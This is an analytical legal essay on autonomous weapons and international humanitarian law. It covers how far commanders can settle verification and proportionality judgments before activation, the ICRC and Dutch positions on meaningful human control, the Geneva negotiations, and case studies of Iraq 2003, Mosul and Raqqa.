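Sari then considers two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, which circles an area looking for a target and destroys it by diving into it. A crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It flies to a set area, detects radar emissions and compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air defence radars. It attacks the transmitter if the signal matches, but aborts if the radar switches off before impact. According to one account Sari cites, it can search for two and a half hours.

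Before launch, people complete the legal characterization by deciding that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets, building the library of radar signals and setting how close a match must be. The Harpy then gathers some of the information, applies the reliability test and selects the individual target. Sari considers its share of the work modest because it recognizes a radar by the same emission that defines the category. It also attacks as soon as it has a match, so it does not have to keep an identification up to date. But the signal does not show who is near the radar.

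Rafael's SPICE-250 guided bomb has software that recognizes types of target in camera images. In standard use, a human operator assigns each bomb a particular target. Rafael has left users to set their own policies on whether a bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target, and has mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade.

Sari imagines a freer use of such a weapon, in which it would search an area for mobile air defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It would rank the targets it found, divide the attack among them and track each one until impact. This is a thought experiment about where the technology could lead, and Sari offers no evidence that any force uses the bomb this way.

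In this version, people still set the categories, the target profiles (stored descriptions), the required certainty and the ranking rules, but the weapon does more of the verifying than the Harpy does. It classifies objects by learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so the reliability of a match depends on how well the two correspond. It also has to keep its identification current while it tracks the target. If the software kept adjusting its own profiles or thresholds, it could change the legal characterization that people thought they had settled.

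### Why proportionality is harder to settle early

A missile launcher is a military objective wherever it is parked, and it will very likely still be one next week. The ICRC calls such objects military objectives "by nature" and accepts that their status varies less than that of, say, a hotel housing troops. But whether a strike on the launcher would be proportionate can change, because the expected civilian harm depends on where the launcher is and who is nearby at the time, and the military advantage depends on what else is happening in the war. Destroying a launcher matters more on the eve of a missile attack than after the enemy has run out of missiles.

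Sari adds an argument from the structure of the rules. Proportionality governs attacks on military objectives, so attackers must verify the target before they can judge whether attacking it is proportionate. They also can't estimate the harm around a target that hasn't been selected. If a weapon selects its target after activation, the proportionality assessment has to come after activation too. He applies the same reasoning to the duties to choose the least harmful means of attack and the least dangerous of several similar targets.

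Planners can estimate a strike's military advantage earlier than they can estimate its civilian harm. Many states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons sent against several radars as part of an assault on an air defence system. A planner may judge each strike by its contribution to defeating the whole system, and could estimate that contribution the day before, but this doesn't help predict who will be near each radar when the weapon strikes. The ICRC adds that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, so a commander can't count a month of unrelated launcher strikes as one attack.

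No treaty limits how long an advance proportionality judgment stays valid. In a 2021 report that Sari cites, Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, listed three open questions: how far ahead attackers may make these assessments, how long an assessment stays valid after the weapon is activated, and whether anyone must then keep it up to date. The ICRC says users must allow for every reasonably foreseeable change across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. It warns that changes become more likely as the area grows, the operation lengthens and the situation becomes more fluid.

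In a simple model, the chance that an advance judgment still holds falls quickly as time passes and as the search area takes in more villages. Suppose a commander judges that strikes around an evacuated village would harm no civilians. If there is a 10 percent chance in any hour that residents begin to return, the chance that the village is still empty is 97 percent after 15 minutes, 77 percent after two and a half hours (the Harpy's search time), and 8 percent after a day. If the search area contains ten such villages, and residents return to each independently, the chance that all ten are still empty after two and a half hours is 7 percent.

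If the residents return, somebody should assess proportionality again, because the commander weighed a different situation. Their return alone does not make a strike disproportionate. Whether a judgment still holds depends more on how quickly the situation changes than on how much time has passed. Over open sea with no civilian traffic, the same judgment might hold for weeks.

### Three ways to comply after activation

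People who activate a weapon remain bound by duties that arise later, and Sari sees three ways for them to comply.

They can keep a person available to make the remaining judgments. The weapon sends back what its sensors detect, and the person assesses the surroundings and decides. This would deal with the tractor, but it takes time and requires a data link that the enemy may jam. A four-minute review would usually come too late against a radar that transmits for two minutes.

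They can leave the proportionality judgment to the weapon's software. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI is not sophisticated enough to make this judgment, which depends on context and values. The four works he cites for this date from 2016 to 2024, so they are poor evidence about the software of 2026. Even with better software, somebody still has to decide how much civilian harm a given advantage can justify, and if the software applies a formula for this, people chose the formula before they knew the case.

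Or they can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This demands the least of the technology, because there is no expected civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. It resembles an approval matrix in which only the "None" column permits an attack. But it also makes the weapon less useful, since an enemy could protect every launcher by parking it beside a farmhouse. Almost any explosion in a town will break windows, and Sari notes that avoiding harm to civilian property is harder than avoiding harm to people.

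Of the three, breaking off the attack comes closest to letting a commander settle proportionality in advance, but it requires giving up every strike whose proportionality might be in doubt. It also works only if the weapon's sensors can detect the civilians.

### The ICRC's position

The ICRC starts from the premise that the law addresses human beings. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision. By definition, no human intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, so people have to make all their legal judgments beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. It cites a landmine treaty that applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine, though it acknowledges that views differ.

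On this view, the user must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every possible strike would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is realistic only under strict limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and only where civilians are absent. It would allow autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature and ban their use against people, whose status can change within seconds when they surrender or are wounded. A missile launcher could qualify as a target, but the fishing boat laying mines could not, because it is a military objective only because of how it is being used.

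Sari accepts that people may complete some judgments early but argues that the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. At activation there is no particular object to classify, so if only humans may make legal determinations, and only before activation, nobody can ever complete verification. A few scholars accept that result, but the ICRC does not. Sari instead rejects the premise that only humans may make these determinations. He finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves each step of verification to people, provided a machine can perform the step as well as the law requires of them. But he thinks the duty to do everything feasible normally requires human involvement where people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than a machine.

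The ICRC has a better answer than Sari allows. A user can sometimes verify an object without picking it out, by making sure that nothing else could trigger the weapon. If enemy submarines are the only things in a closed stretch of water that match a submarine's signature, the user knows that anything the weapon strikes will be an enemy submarine. The ICRC's limits would confine these weapons to cases like this. The dispute then depends largely on how sure anyone can be that the area will stay closed. A commander might be fairly sure for an hour in a desert with one road, but Sari's objection applies fully near a town.

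### Boothby and the United States

William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force legal officer who has written widely on targeting law, is closer to Sari on delegation. As Sari quotes him, Boothby calls Article 57 "agnostic" about whether a human or something else performs the precautions. If no human has been able to ensure compliance in advance, he argues, the system must make the determinations itself. But he also says that if a crewed mission could satisfy the duty to verify and an autonomous one could not, the attacker should use the crewed mission. In 2016 he thought autonomous attacks were unlikely to meet the targeting rules for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places with no civilians.

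Boothby holds that the proportionality duty already applies while a weapon is still determining whether it has found a military objective. Sari replies that the rule does not apply until there is a specific target. The treaty's wording supports Boothby, because it forbids *deciding to launch* an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and people can form expectations before they know the exact target. His reading also gives the rule some force when it is most needed. A commander about to release weapons over a crowded market town should not be able to say that there is nothing to weigh yet. But Sari is right that a judgment made before there is a specific target cannot be complete.

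The United States approaches the matter through definitions in its Geneva submissions. In a September 2025 paper that Sari cites, it described an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can take all the actions needed to engage a target without operator intervention. It argued that the definition should exclude missiles that lock on to a target after launch. In the US account, the operator has already chosen the target, because the operator generally fires such a missile expecting it to find "the target that the operator intends to strike".

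The US approach treats an operator's well-founded expectation of a target as the selection of that target, so in effect it allows a strike to be judged in advance. That is reasonable for a missile making a short flight towards a known ship, but the expectation weakens as the search widens. Sari points out that a missile whose seeker may accept any member of a class within a search area begins to resemble the Harpy. The US approach does not set the point at which expecting a target no longer counts as selecting it.

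The United States and Russia also oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026. That leaves each state to decide how much existing law lets a commander settle in advance.

### The Geneva negotiations

A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been trying to narrow these differences under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, was written on the understanding that no part had consensus until every part did. The revised text of 5 June 2026, which Sari analyzes, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. A weapon still fits this description if a person chooses only a category of targets in advance, but not if the person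 chooses the specific target or group of targets. Sari uses the same distinction to divide the duty to verify.

The June text calls for human judgment and control but does not require constant direct control. Users must ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a human must answer for the assessment while a machine does some of the work, which would fit Sari's view, or that only a human may make the assessment, as the ICRC believes. The chair's commentary does not resolve the question, and some governments want the weaker meaning. Türkiye told the group that references to human judgment and control set no new legal standard, according to a UN transcript.

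UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists draft reports of 7 July and 3 September, followed by a final report. The July draft would have prohibited using autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also dropped a provision from earlier versions that limited the weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to restore it. The paper gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to carrying civilians before the strike. Without the restriction, a commander could send an autonomous weapon after objects whose status is likely to change between the judgment and the attack.

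The convention's review conference took up the question in November. At the halfway point, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors could block a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

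On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to begin developing rules. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by The New Indian Express, described the decision as opening a path towards an international agreement. Under the mandate, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. Until states agree on more, the legal adviser to a commander who wants to release a Harpy must work from Article 57 or its customary equivalent, and neither the treaty nor the negotiators have settled which reading of it to apply.

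## Whether guidance given in advance counts as control

Article 57 places duties on everyone who plans or decides on an attack, but it does not settle how much any one of them controls it. Governments have argued about control mainly in connection with autonomous weapons. Many want "meaningful human control" but disagree about what it is. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control*, identify one source of disagreement, which is that the control could be over the weapon itself or over the wider situation in which people use it. A commander who wrote guidance last week cannot control a bomb that is already falling, but may have shaped most of the situation in which a crew dropped it.

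### Four meanings of control

To "control" a strike can mean to cause it, set its limits, be able to intervene in it, or have to answer for it. Suppose a commander lets the crews of armed drones attack loaded missile launchers in open country without asking anyone, provided they see no civilians nearby. Four days later, while the commander is asleep, a crew finds a launcher and destroys it.

| Meaning of control | The commander | The crew |
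|---|---|---|
| Causing the strike | Gave the permission that made it possible, but did not pick this launcher | Found the launcher and fired the missile |
| Setting its limits | Chose the kind of target, the area and the permitted civilian harm | Could tighten the limits by holding fire, but not loosen them |
| Being able to intervene | Could have changed the order during the four days, but not while asleep | Could hold fire until the last moment, and perhaps steer the missile away after that |
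| Being answerable | Answers for the order and for what it foreseeably led to | Answers for identifying the target and deciding to fire |

Whether the commander caused anything depends on which outcome is meant. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) quotes a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Under this test, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not come about without that order. The sleeping commander meets the second condition, because the crew would have had no authority to attack without the order. But the first condition is not met, because the same order would not have led to this strike if cloud had hidden the road or the drone had been 20 kilometres further south.

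Advance guidance gives a commander more control over what crews leave alone than over what they hit. An order not to attack launchers in towns works wherever the launchers turn up, as long as crews obey it and can tell a town from open country.

Answerability is the easiest of the four to assign, but it is weak evidence of the other three. A government can make a commander answer for everything subordinates do. The commander then has a good reason to write careful orders, but knows no more about the truck on the road than before.

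### The wider loop

People who debate autonomous weapons often ask whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning the process of selecting and attacking a target. A human in the loop selects the target. A human on the loop can stop a weapon that selects its own targets. If the human is out of the loop, nobody can stop such a weapon after activation.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) argues that looking only at what a weapon does once active leaves out most of the human decisions. The report comes from two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law. It distinguishes a narrow loop, which covers what the weapon does once active, from a "wider loop" that covers the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose kinds of target and weapons, and consider the consequences for civilians. Nobody can recall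 the Harpy, a loitering weapon that hunts radars, so humans are outside its narrow loop, but people decided what it would hunt, where and for how long. On this view, the main decision to use force comes earlier, when someone decides to activate the weapon.

The two councils counted an early decision as control only if the person deciding had enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, and the weapon had passed realistic tests. They said that pressing a button when it lights up, with no other information, "definitely does not" qualify. They also accepted that control weakens as a weapon operates for longer, moves more freely or enters a more changeable environment. In its reply, the Dutch government repeated the condition that humans must have meaningful control within the wider loop.

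Mark Roorda makes a similar case from NATO procedure in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015). He goes through the six phases of planning and finds people applying legal and military standards in each. He argues that the law requires the results of an attack decision to be acceptable, which people can achieve by choosing where and when to use a weapon. In his view, no law requires the weapon to tell soldiers from civilians by itself.

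In Roorda's account, the central decision comes at the point of no return, after which humans can no longer influence the violence. For a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, this point comes some time after launch. For a machine that searches an area for tanks, it comes at launch, before anyone knows which tank it will hit. Whoever lets the process pass this point needs to know the present situation, how the weapon is likely to behave, what could change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the orders and the law require. A person who is not convinced that the results will be acceptable has to postpone the decision.

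### A pilot above the clouds

Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher who spoke with more than 50 military practitioners, tested the usual idea of control by applying it to a crewed aircraft. *Autonomous weapons*, her post on an ICRC blog, uses the example of a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a folder with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to hit, the recommended bombs, an estimate of civilian harm and the weather forecast. Staff at headquarters have already vetted and validated the target. "Finding" the compound means flying to where the bombs can reach it. The pilot typically does not confirm the target by eye, because of the cloud and because the bombs steer themselves to coordinates by GPS. The expected civilian harm is low, so the pilot may not need to ask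 for permission to strike. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyzes the law.

If control means judging the target at the moment of release, this pilot has very little of it, despite being in the cockpit. Ekelhof concludes that control is "distributed" among many people, and that it is better to ask how the military organization ensures control than whether the pilot has it. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she extends the argument to intelligence staff, who she says arguably do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work.

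The example is good evidence that the last person to act may not be the one who made most of the judgments, but it is weak evidence about fast strikes, because the staff had studied this compound and Ekelhof describes the mission as deliberate. She adds that pilots on dynamic missions receive only the information they need to attack effectively, and may not know what type of target they are hitting. These pilots depend on other people's judgment at least as much as the pilot in the example, but those people have had only minutes to judge the target.

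The three Dutch accounts are also not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be. Ekelhof was an observer at meetings of the committee that wrote the 2015 report, and the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned her research. Roorda thanks her and a member of the same committee for their comments.

### The case for control in advance

Together these accounts suggest an argument with four premises, each of which is open to an objection.

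1. *Several people can share control of one attack, even if they act at different times.* The F-16 mission works this way. The objection is that each person may assume that somebody else made the difficult judgment. The pilot trusts the board that validated the target, and the board trusted the analysts. A defender can reply that a staff can assign each judgment to a named person and check afterwards that the person made it. That is a good reply for deliberate targeting, but in a fast strike some judgments, such as how reliable the intelligence is, have no step of their own.

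2. *A person can exercise control by settling now what people may consider later.* Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains how this works for individuals. Someone who has decided to go to Boston on Friday no longer debates whether to go, but does have to decide how, and rules out a lunch in Chicago that day. The plan limits later deliberation and gives it a task. In the same way, a crew doesn't debate whether launchers matter, but has to work out whether this truck is one. The objection is that Bratman's traveller remembers why the trip mattered and can reconsider, whereas a crew has only the commander's words. Commanders can reply by explaining their purpose and saying when crews should ask again. Bratman's account supports the claim that early decisions are real decisions, at least in the sense of setting limits. It also implies that they are incomplete,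 because a plan that left nothing to work out would not need later deliberation.

3. *The commander can foresee well enough what the guidance will lead to.* Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) gives a reason for doubt. A canoeist may study a set of rapids and plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut right. Once in the water, the canoeist relies on skill and on what the current is doing. Suchman concludes that plans are resources for action but do not determine its course. The reply is that a commander needs to foresee only the range of likely results, and can narrow the range by limiting the area, the duration and the kinds of target. This works better for a radar on an empty coast than for a truck in farmland.

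4. *The people who apply the guidance will do roughly what the commander would have wanted.* They may instead stretch "open country" to cover a hamlet, or follow the order to the letter after its purpose has lapsed. Training and a clear statement of intent reduce both risks. But this reply admits that the crew's judgment does part of the work, so the commander does not control the strike alone.

If all four premises hold, it is fair to say that the commander, through guidance, shares control of later strikes with the people who carry it out. The premise about foresight is the weakest of the four when nobody has yet seen the target.

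### Why targets of opportunity are different

The international lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of science Tamburrini accept that control at the planning stage may work for deliberate targeting, as long as planners know the targets exist and can map them with reasonable certainty. But they call the Dutch approach "largely unhelpful with regard to dynamic targeting", which pursues targets of opportunity.

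The F-16 pilot's folder helps explain why. However carefully the staff plans, it cannot supply coordinates or estimate civilian harm for a launcher that has not arrived, because the facts it needs do not exist yet. It can only write a conditional instruction, such as to attack a loaded launcher if one appears in open country with no civilians nearby. Someone still has to find out whether those conditions are met, and a mistake could kill civilians.

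Amoroso and Tamburrini also object that the Dutch approach leaves weapons with "unrestrained autonomy after deployment", which is dangerous where civilians live. A state owes those civilians a duty of care, but would have nobody able to act on it. They cite the Harpy NG, a version of the Harpy that can search for up to nine hours. In the earlier example of an evacuated village, if there is a 10 percent chance in any hour that residents begin to return, the chance that the village is still empty after nine hours is 39 percent.

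"Unrestrained" is too strong, since the 2015 report wanted limits on the kind of target, the area and the time. "Unsupervised" would be fairer, but the objection still holds, because a limit set at launch can't change when a family comes home. The ICRC made a similar criticism in 2019. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, it said that "human control in the wider loop" did not adequately capture what the law requires.

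Roorda nearly concedes that planning alone is not enough. His list of ways to reduce uncertainty includes "limiting operations that lead to dynamic targeting situations", and the NATO process he defends requires more data and a further approval before an attack on a dynamic target.

The objection is much weaker against a strike with a crew, because the crew can make the judgments that planners could not. It counts against the claim that planning is enough for control, but not against the claim that planning contributes to it. Roorda's own test leads to the same conclusion. When a crew attacks a launcher, the point of no return comes when the crew releases its missile or the missile can no longer be diverted, not when the commander signs the order. The crew, or whoever approves the attack, then makes the central decision. The commander keeps control in the sense of having set the limits.

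### Whether the strike follows the commander's reasons

A commander and a crew who each control part of a strike may still fail to control it together. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give two conditions for checking this. They wrote about machines and the people around them, but the conditions also fit a chain of command.

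The "tracking" condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition depends on when a person made a decision, so advance guidance can satisfy both.

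Suppose the commander ordered attacks on launchers to protect a city, and at noon the enemy agrees to surrender them. An hour later, a crew sees a loaded launcher driving slowly through open country towards the handover point. The system responds to the commander's reason if headquarters has told the crew about the agreement, or if the crew asks why the launcher isn't hiding. A crew that only checks that the launcher is loaded, in open country and away from civilians will fire. The strike would follow the order but fail the tracking condition, because destroying the launcher no longer protects the city.

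Tracing can fail even when the strike makes sense. A commander might sign a staff officer's draft without reading it, while the officer assumes the commander will weigh the moral questions and the crew assumes both already have. A court might still find someone to punish, but nobody understood the decision as their own. Calling control "distributed" is dangerous in practice because the description may be accurate even when none of these people made the judgment.

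These conditions favor guidance people can question and update over guidance they can only apply. They don't settle how responsive a system must be, and no crew can respond to every fact that might matter to its commander.

### Control graded by weapon and mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini want to replace the search for a single standard of control with rules that vary by case. They use a scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

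1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects targets, and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

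By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules based on the mission, its location and how the weapon works. Deliberate targeting could use level 3, because people chose the targets during planning and an operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 4 could be acceptable for defences that shoot down incoming shells and rockets, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. A weapon's ability to loiter or learn would be a reason to keep it at level 1 or 2.

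Level 5 is control by advance guidance alone, and Amoroso and Tamburrini reject it unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target. They compare two uses of missiles that guide themselves to a target. In the first, an operator fires several at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. This counts as level 1 because a person chose those tanks. In the second, an operator draws a "kill box" on a map, and a missile attacks whatever it finds there that fits its target description. The missile appears to choose the target in this case, though they call it borderline.

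Britain's Brimstone missile can work in the second way. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an early version that worked only in this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify it so a person could pick out the target with a laser. The rules of engagement were themselves advance guidance, and they required someone to judge the particular target.

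The Dutch advisers moved in the same direction. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an update requested by the government, drops "in the loop" and its variants as unhelpful. It adopts the five levels, declares level 5 incompatible with the law of armed conflict and calls for an explicit ban. Yet it says that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the decision-making process human control should come, which is close to the 2015 position. It lists the Harpy among partially autonomous weapons, although a weapon that seeks out radars by criteria set before launch seems to fit level 5. The update therefore moves less far from the wider loop than its call for a ban suggests. In its reply, the Dutch government noted that states had not agreed on what "meaningful human control" means or on where partial autonomy ends and full autonomy begins.

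Under the graded approach, a missile launcher found by chance can clearly be attacked only if a person chooses to attack it. This requirement fixes the main defect of planning-stage control. But the scale mainly measures who chooses, not how well they choose. An operator at level 2 who has ten seconds to pick one of three trucks may exercise less judgment than an operator at level 3 who has five minutes to approve or reject one. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize this, and they also require operators to have training and software they can understand. Commanders would have to add time and information about the surroundings, which they can partly secure in advance by limiting how many targets one crew handles.

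### Calm judgments and hurried ones

The person facing the target may also be tired, frightened or rushed. AIV and CAVV mention research, cited by the engineer and philosopher Jason Millar, in which seemingly trivial conditions such as background noise or a dirty workplace made people's ethical decisions less consistent. A commander working a week ahead can ask a lawyer, invite objections and compare one kind of target with another. This may be the best argument for advance guidance other than speed.

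A limit set in advance by the commander is also fairer. Suppose five officers on different shifts would accept at most 0, 2, 4, 8 and 15 civilian deaths to destroy the same loaded launcher. If a strike is likely to kill five people, two of the officers will approve it and three will refuse. Whether the family in the farmhouse lives then depends on which officer is on duty. The commander's limit would give the family the same protection on every shift.

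Real experts do disagree about such cases. In an experiment reported in *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military officers and academic specialists in the ethics and law of war how much civilian harm would be proportionate in hypothetical attacks, and the answers varied widely. This supports the worry that the outcome of a strike depends on who decides.

The participants in the experiment judged scenarios on paper, away from any battle, and still disagreed, so moving a decision to a quieter time will not by itself produce agreement. The experiment does not show that hurried judgments are worse than calm ones. Individual answers are also limited evidence of what a commander, a lawyer and an intelligence officer would decide after talking it through, and the disagreement doesn't show whose answer was right. Advance guidance makes strikes more consistent mainly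 because one person's answer replaces many, and that answer could come from either end of the range.

A mistake in the guidance then spreads to every strike that relies on it. Suppose the commander orders officers to approve any strike on a loaded launcher that is likely to kill no more than eight civilians, when the launcher's importance could justify four at most. All five officers now approve the strike on the farmhouse, including the three who would have refused. The commander can reduce this risk by making the number a ceiling and leaving officers free to refuse below it. Whether the family survived would again depend partly on who was on duty, and a launcher left intact might kill people elsewhere, but no officer could accept more civilian deaths than the commander had allowed.

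## What past campaigns show about strikes run on advance guidance

A limit on civilian deaths protects civilians only if someone soundly estimates how many a strike will kill and the crew aims at the right building. In Iraq in 2003, and in Mosul, Raqqa, Gaza and Iran, commanders had decided a great deal in advance and civilians still died, though not always for the same reason. These cases are a skewed sample, because people investigate disasters far more often than uneventful strikes.

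### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

For the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, US Central Command took the top 55 names on a CIA "Black List" as its most-wanted list. It treated Iraqi leaders as time-sensitive targets because opportunities to strike them were fleeting, and as high-value targets because it thought attacking them would help end major combat successfully. In its study of the invasion, Human Rights Watch counted 50 air attacks on leaders, none of which killed the intended target.

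Commanders had already decided who was worth attacking and how much expected civilian harm required senior approval. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorize any strike estimated to cause more than 30 civilian casualties. Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint Staff told reporters that lawyers still reviewed fleeting targets, though much faster than usual, and that these targets "all fit into pre-thought out criteria". The people on duty had to locate a leader, confirm that he was there and work out who else was nearby.

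The strikes often relied on the target's phone to locate him. Thuraya satellite phones contained a GPS chip, and US intelligence could intercept the phone's position, although this didn't show who was holding it. According to the manufacturer, the position was accurate only to within 100 metres, so the caller could have been anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres. Half of the satellite-guided bombs were expected to land within 13 metres of the aim point, and a circle of that radius covers less than 2 percent of the area where the caller might have been.

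On 7 April 2003, intelligence suggested that Saddam Hussein was meeting one or both of his sons in the Mansur district of Baghdad. A B-1B bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a house there 45 minutes later. The flight took about 12 minutes, which left 33 to interpret the report, prepare the attack and get it approved. The bombs killed an estimated 18 civilians, and Saddam Hussein survived. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that the staff had not had time to estimate civilian harm adequately. Rumsfeld's threshold depended on that estimate, so it was of little use.

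Advance approval did not make up for the weak location data. The list established that Saddam Hussein was an important target, which probably nobody on duty doubted, but not which house he was in. Advance approval may even have made the problem worse if officers weighed the civilian harm against the full value of killing him, without accounting for the chance that he wasn't there. If killing a leader who was certainly in the house would justify 20 civilian deaths, a one-in-20 chance that he was there would justify only one.

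Each strike probably had a low chance of success. If the strikes had been independent and each had even a 10 percent chance of killing its target, the chance that all 50 would fail was about 0.5 percent. Commanders might have noticed this much sooner, but a senior Central Command official said the process for assessing strikes was "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting. An Air Force study of the earlier campaign in Afghanistan had found no mechanism for measuring how well time-sensitive targeting worked. In Yugoslavia in 1999, by contrast, the United States and NATO changed their rules of engagement after aircrews mistook civilian convoys for military ones.

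Human Rights Watch recommended that forces never strike on satellite phone intercepts alone, and that they strike in crowded areas only on highly reliable intelligence. A commander could have issued both rules before the war. A general accuracy standard would have helped less. In the Army's 2023 sample table, a location accurate to within 100 metres is enough to attack a heavy rocket launcher. That may be sensible in a desert, but in Mansur many homes would lie within 100 metres of the reported location.

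Speed alone does not explain the failures, because Human Rights Watch also counts Iraqi forces in the field as emerging targets, and it found no civilian casualties from air strikes on them except where aircraft used cluster bombs. Tanks are easier to recognize from the air than one man inside a house. Strikes planned before the war also generally did little harm to civilians. Staffs had estimated the harm months ahead and briefed President Bush on about two dozen of the targets most dangerous to civilians, and forces hit 20 of them.

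The evidence that all 50 strikes failed is strong, because most of the wanted men were later found alive and US forces captured many of them. The evidence on civilian deaths covers too few of the strikes to give a rate for all 50. Investigators confirmed 42 civilian deaths in four of the strikes: one at a farm in Dura, 17 in Basra, six in Karrada and 18 in Mansur. Two further sets of strikes, which killed 49 people, may also have been aimed at leaders.

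Human Rights Watch's investigators did not see the intelligence behind the strikes. The Pentagon said that other sources supported the phone data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. Human Rights Watch accepted that officers had looked for such support, but inferred from the results of the strikes that the support was poor. Its investigator Marc Garlasco had analyzed targets at the Pentagon during the invasion and moved to Human Rights Watch days after Baghdad fell, the Pulitzer Center reported. He knew the process unusually well, but he was also judging work he had taken part in.

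### Mosul and Raqqa

In December 2016, during the battle for Mosul, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the US-led coalition against the Islamic State, let officers closer to the front call in strikes without going through a strike cell in Baghdad. The coalition said this decentralized decisions but did not loosen the rules.

On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped one 500-pound bomb on a house in western Mosul to kill two snipers. Commanders had already decided that Islamic State fighters were targets. They had also set out who could approve an attack and what harm needed higher approval. The officers on duty had to judge who was inside the house. The US military's investigation concluded that at least 105 civilians died. It said that the bomb had set off explosives the Islamic State had placed in the house, which some residents disputed. It also said that nobody involved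 in the approval had known about the people sheltering inside. Clouds had blocked surveillance for the previous two days.

The snipers were real, and according to the military, the staff followed its procedures. The mistake was in judging who was nearby, which no decision about a category of targets could have settled. It isn't clear that the earlier approval process would have prevented the deaths, because clouds would also have obscured the area for a general in Baghdad.

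The Pentagon commissioned the best study of Raqqa, which the coalition helped to capture between June and October 2017, from RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military. Researchers interviewed more than 80 people and read strike logs and after-action reports, according to RAND's essay on the study, which the Syrian activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently reposted as *Civilian Casualties*. They found that the vast majority of air strikes were dynamic, often called in by fighters on the ground, and left little time to reduce the risk to civilians.

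RAND named conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence as the major causes of civilian casualties, Military Times (2022) reported. An earlier decision by the United States to limit how many of its troops could be in Raqqa, and where they could go, reduced the intelligence available to the people approving strikes. Baldor, who covered the study for the Associated Press, wrote that more troops on the ground could have provided better information about both targets and civilians.

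RAND also found that the coalition concentrated on the risk of each strike and largely ignored the long-term effect on people's livelihoods, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (2022). When a threshold applies only to single strikes, officers can find the destruction of one building after another acceptable without anyone asking how many are left in the city.

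The number of dead is uncertain. The coalition counted 178, while the outside estimates that RAND cited ran from 744 to 1,600. In 2017 Townsend challenged critics to find "a more precise air campaign in the history of warfare". He may have been right about the campaign's precision, but that does not answer the critics. *Through the Rubble* (2020), a study by the Dutch peace organization PAX and the air strike monitoring group Airwars, concluded that precision was not a key determinant of civilian harm in cities. A bomb that hits its aim point can still kill a family in the basement if nobody knew they were there.

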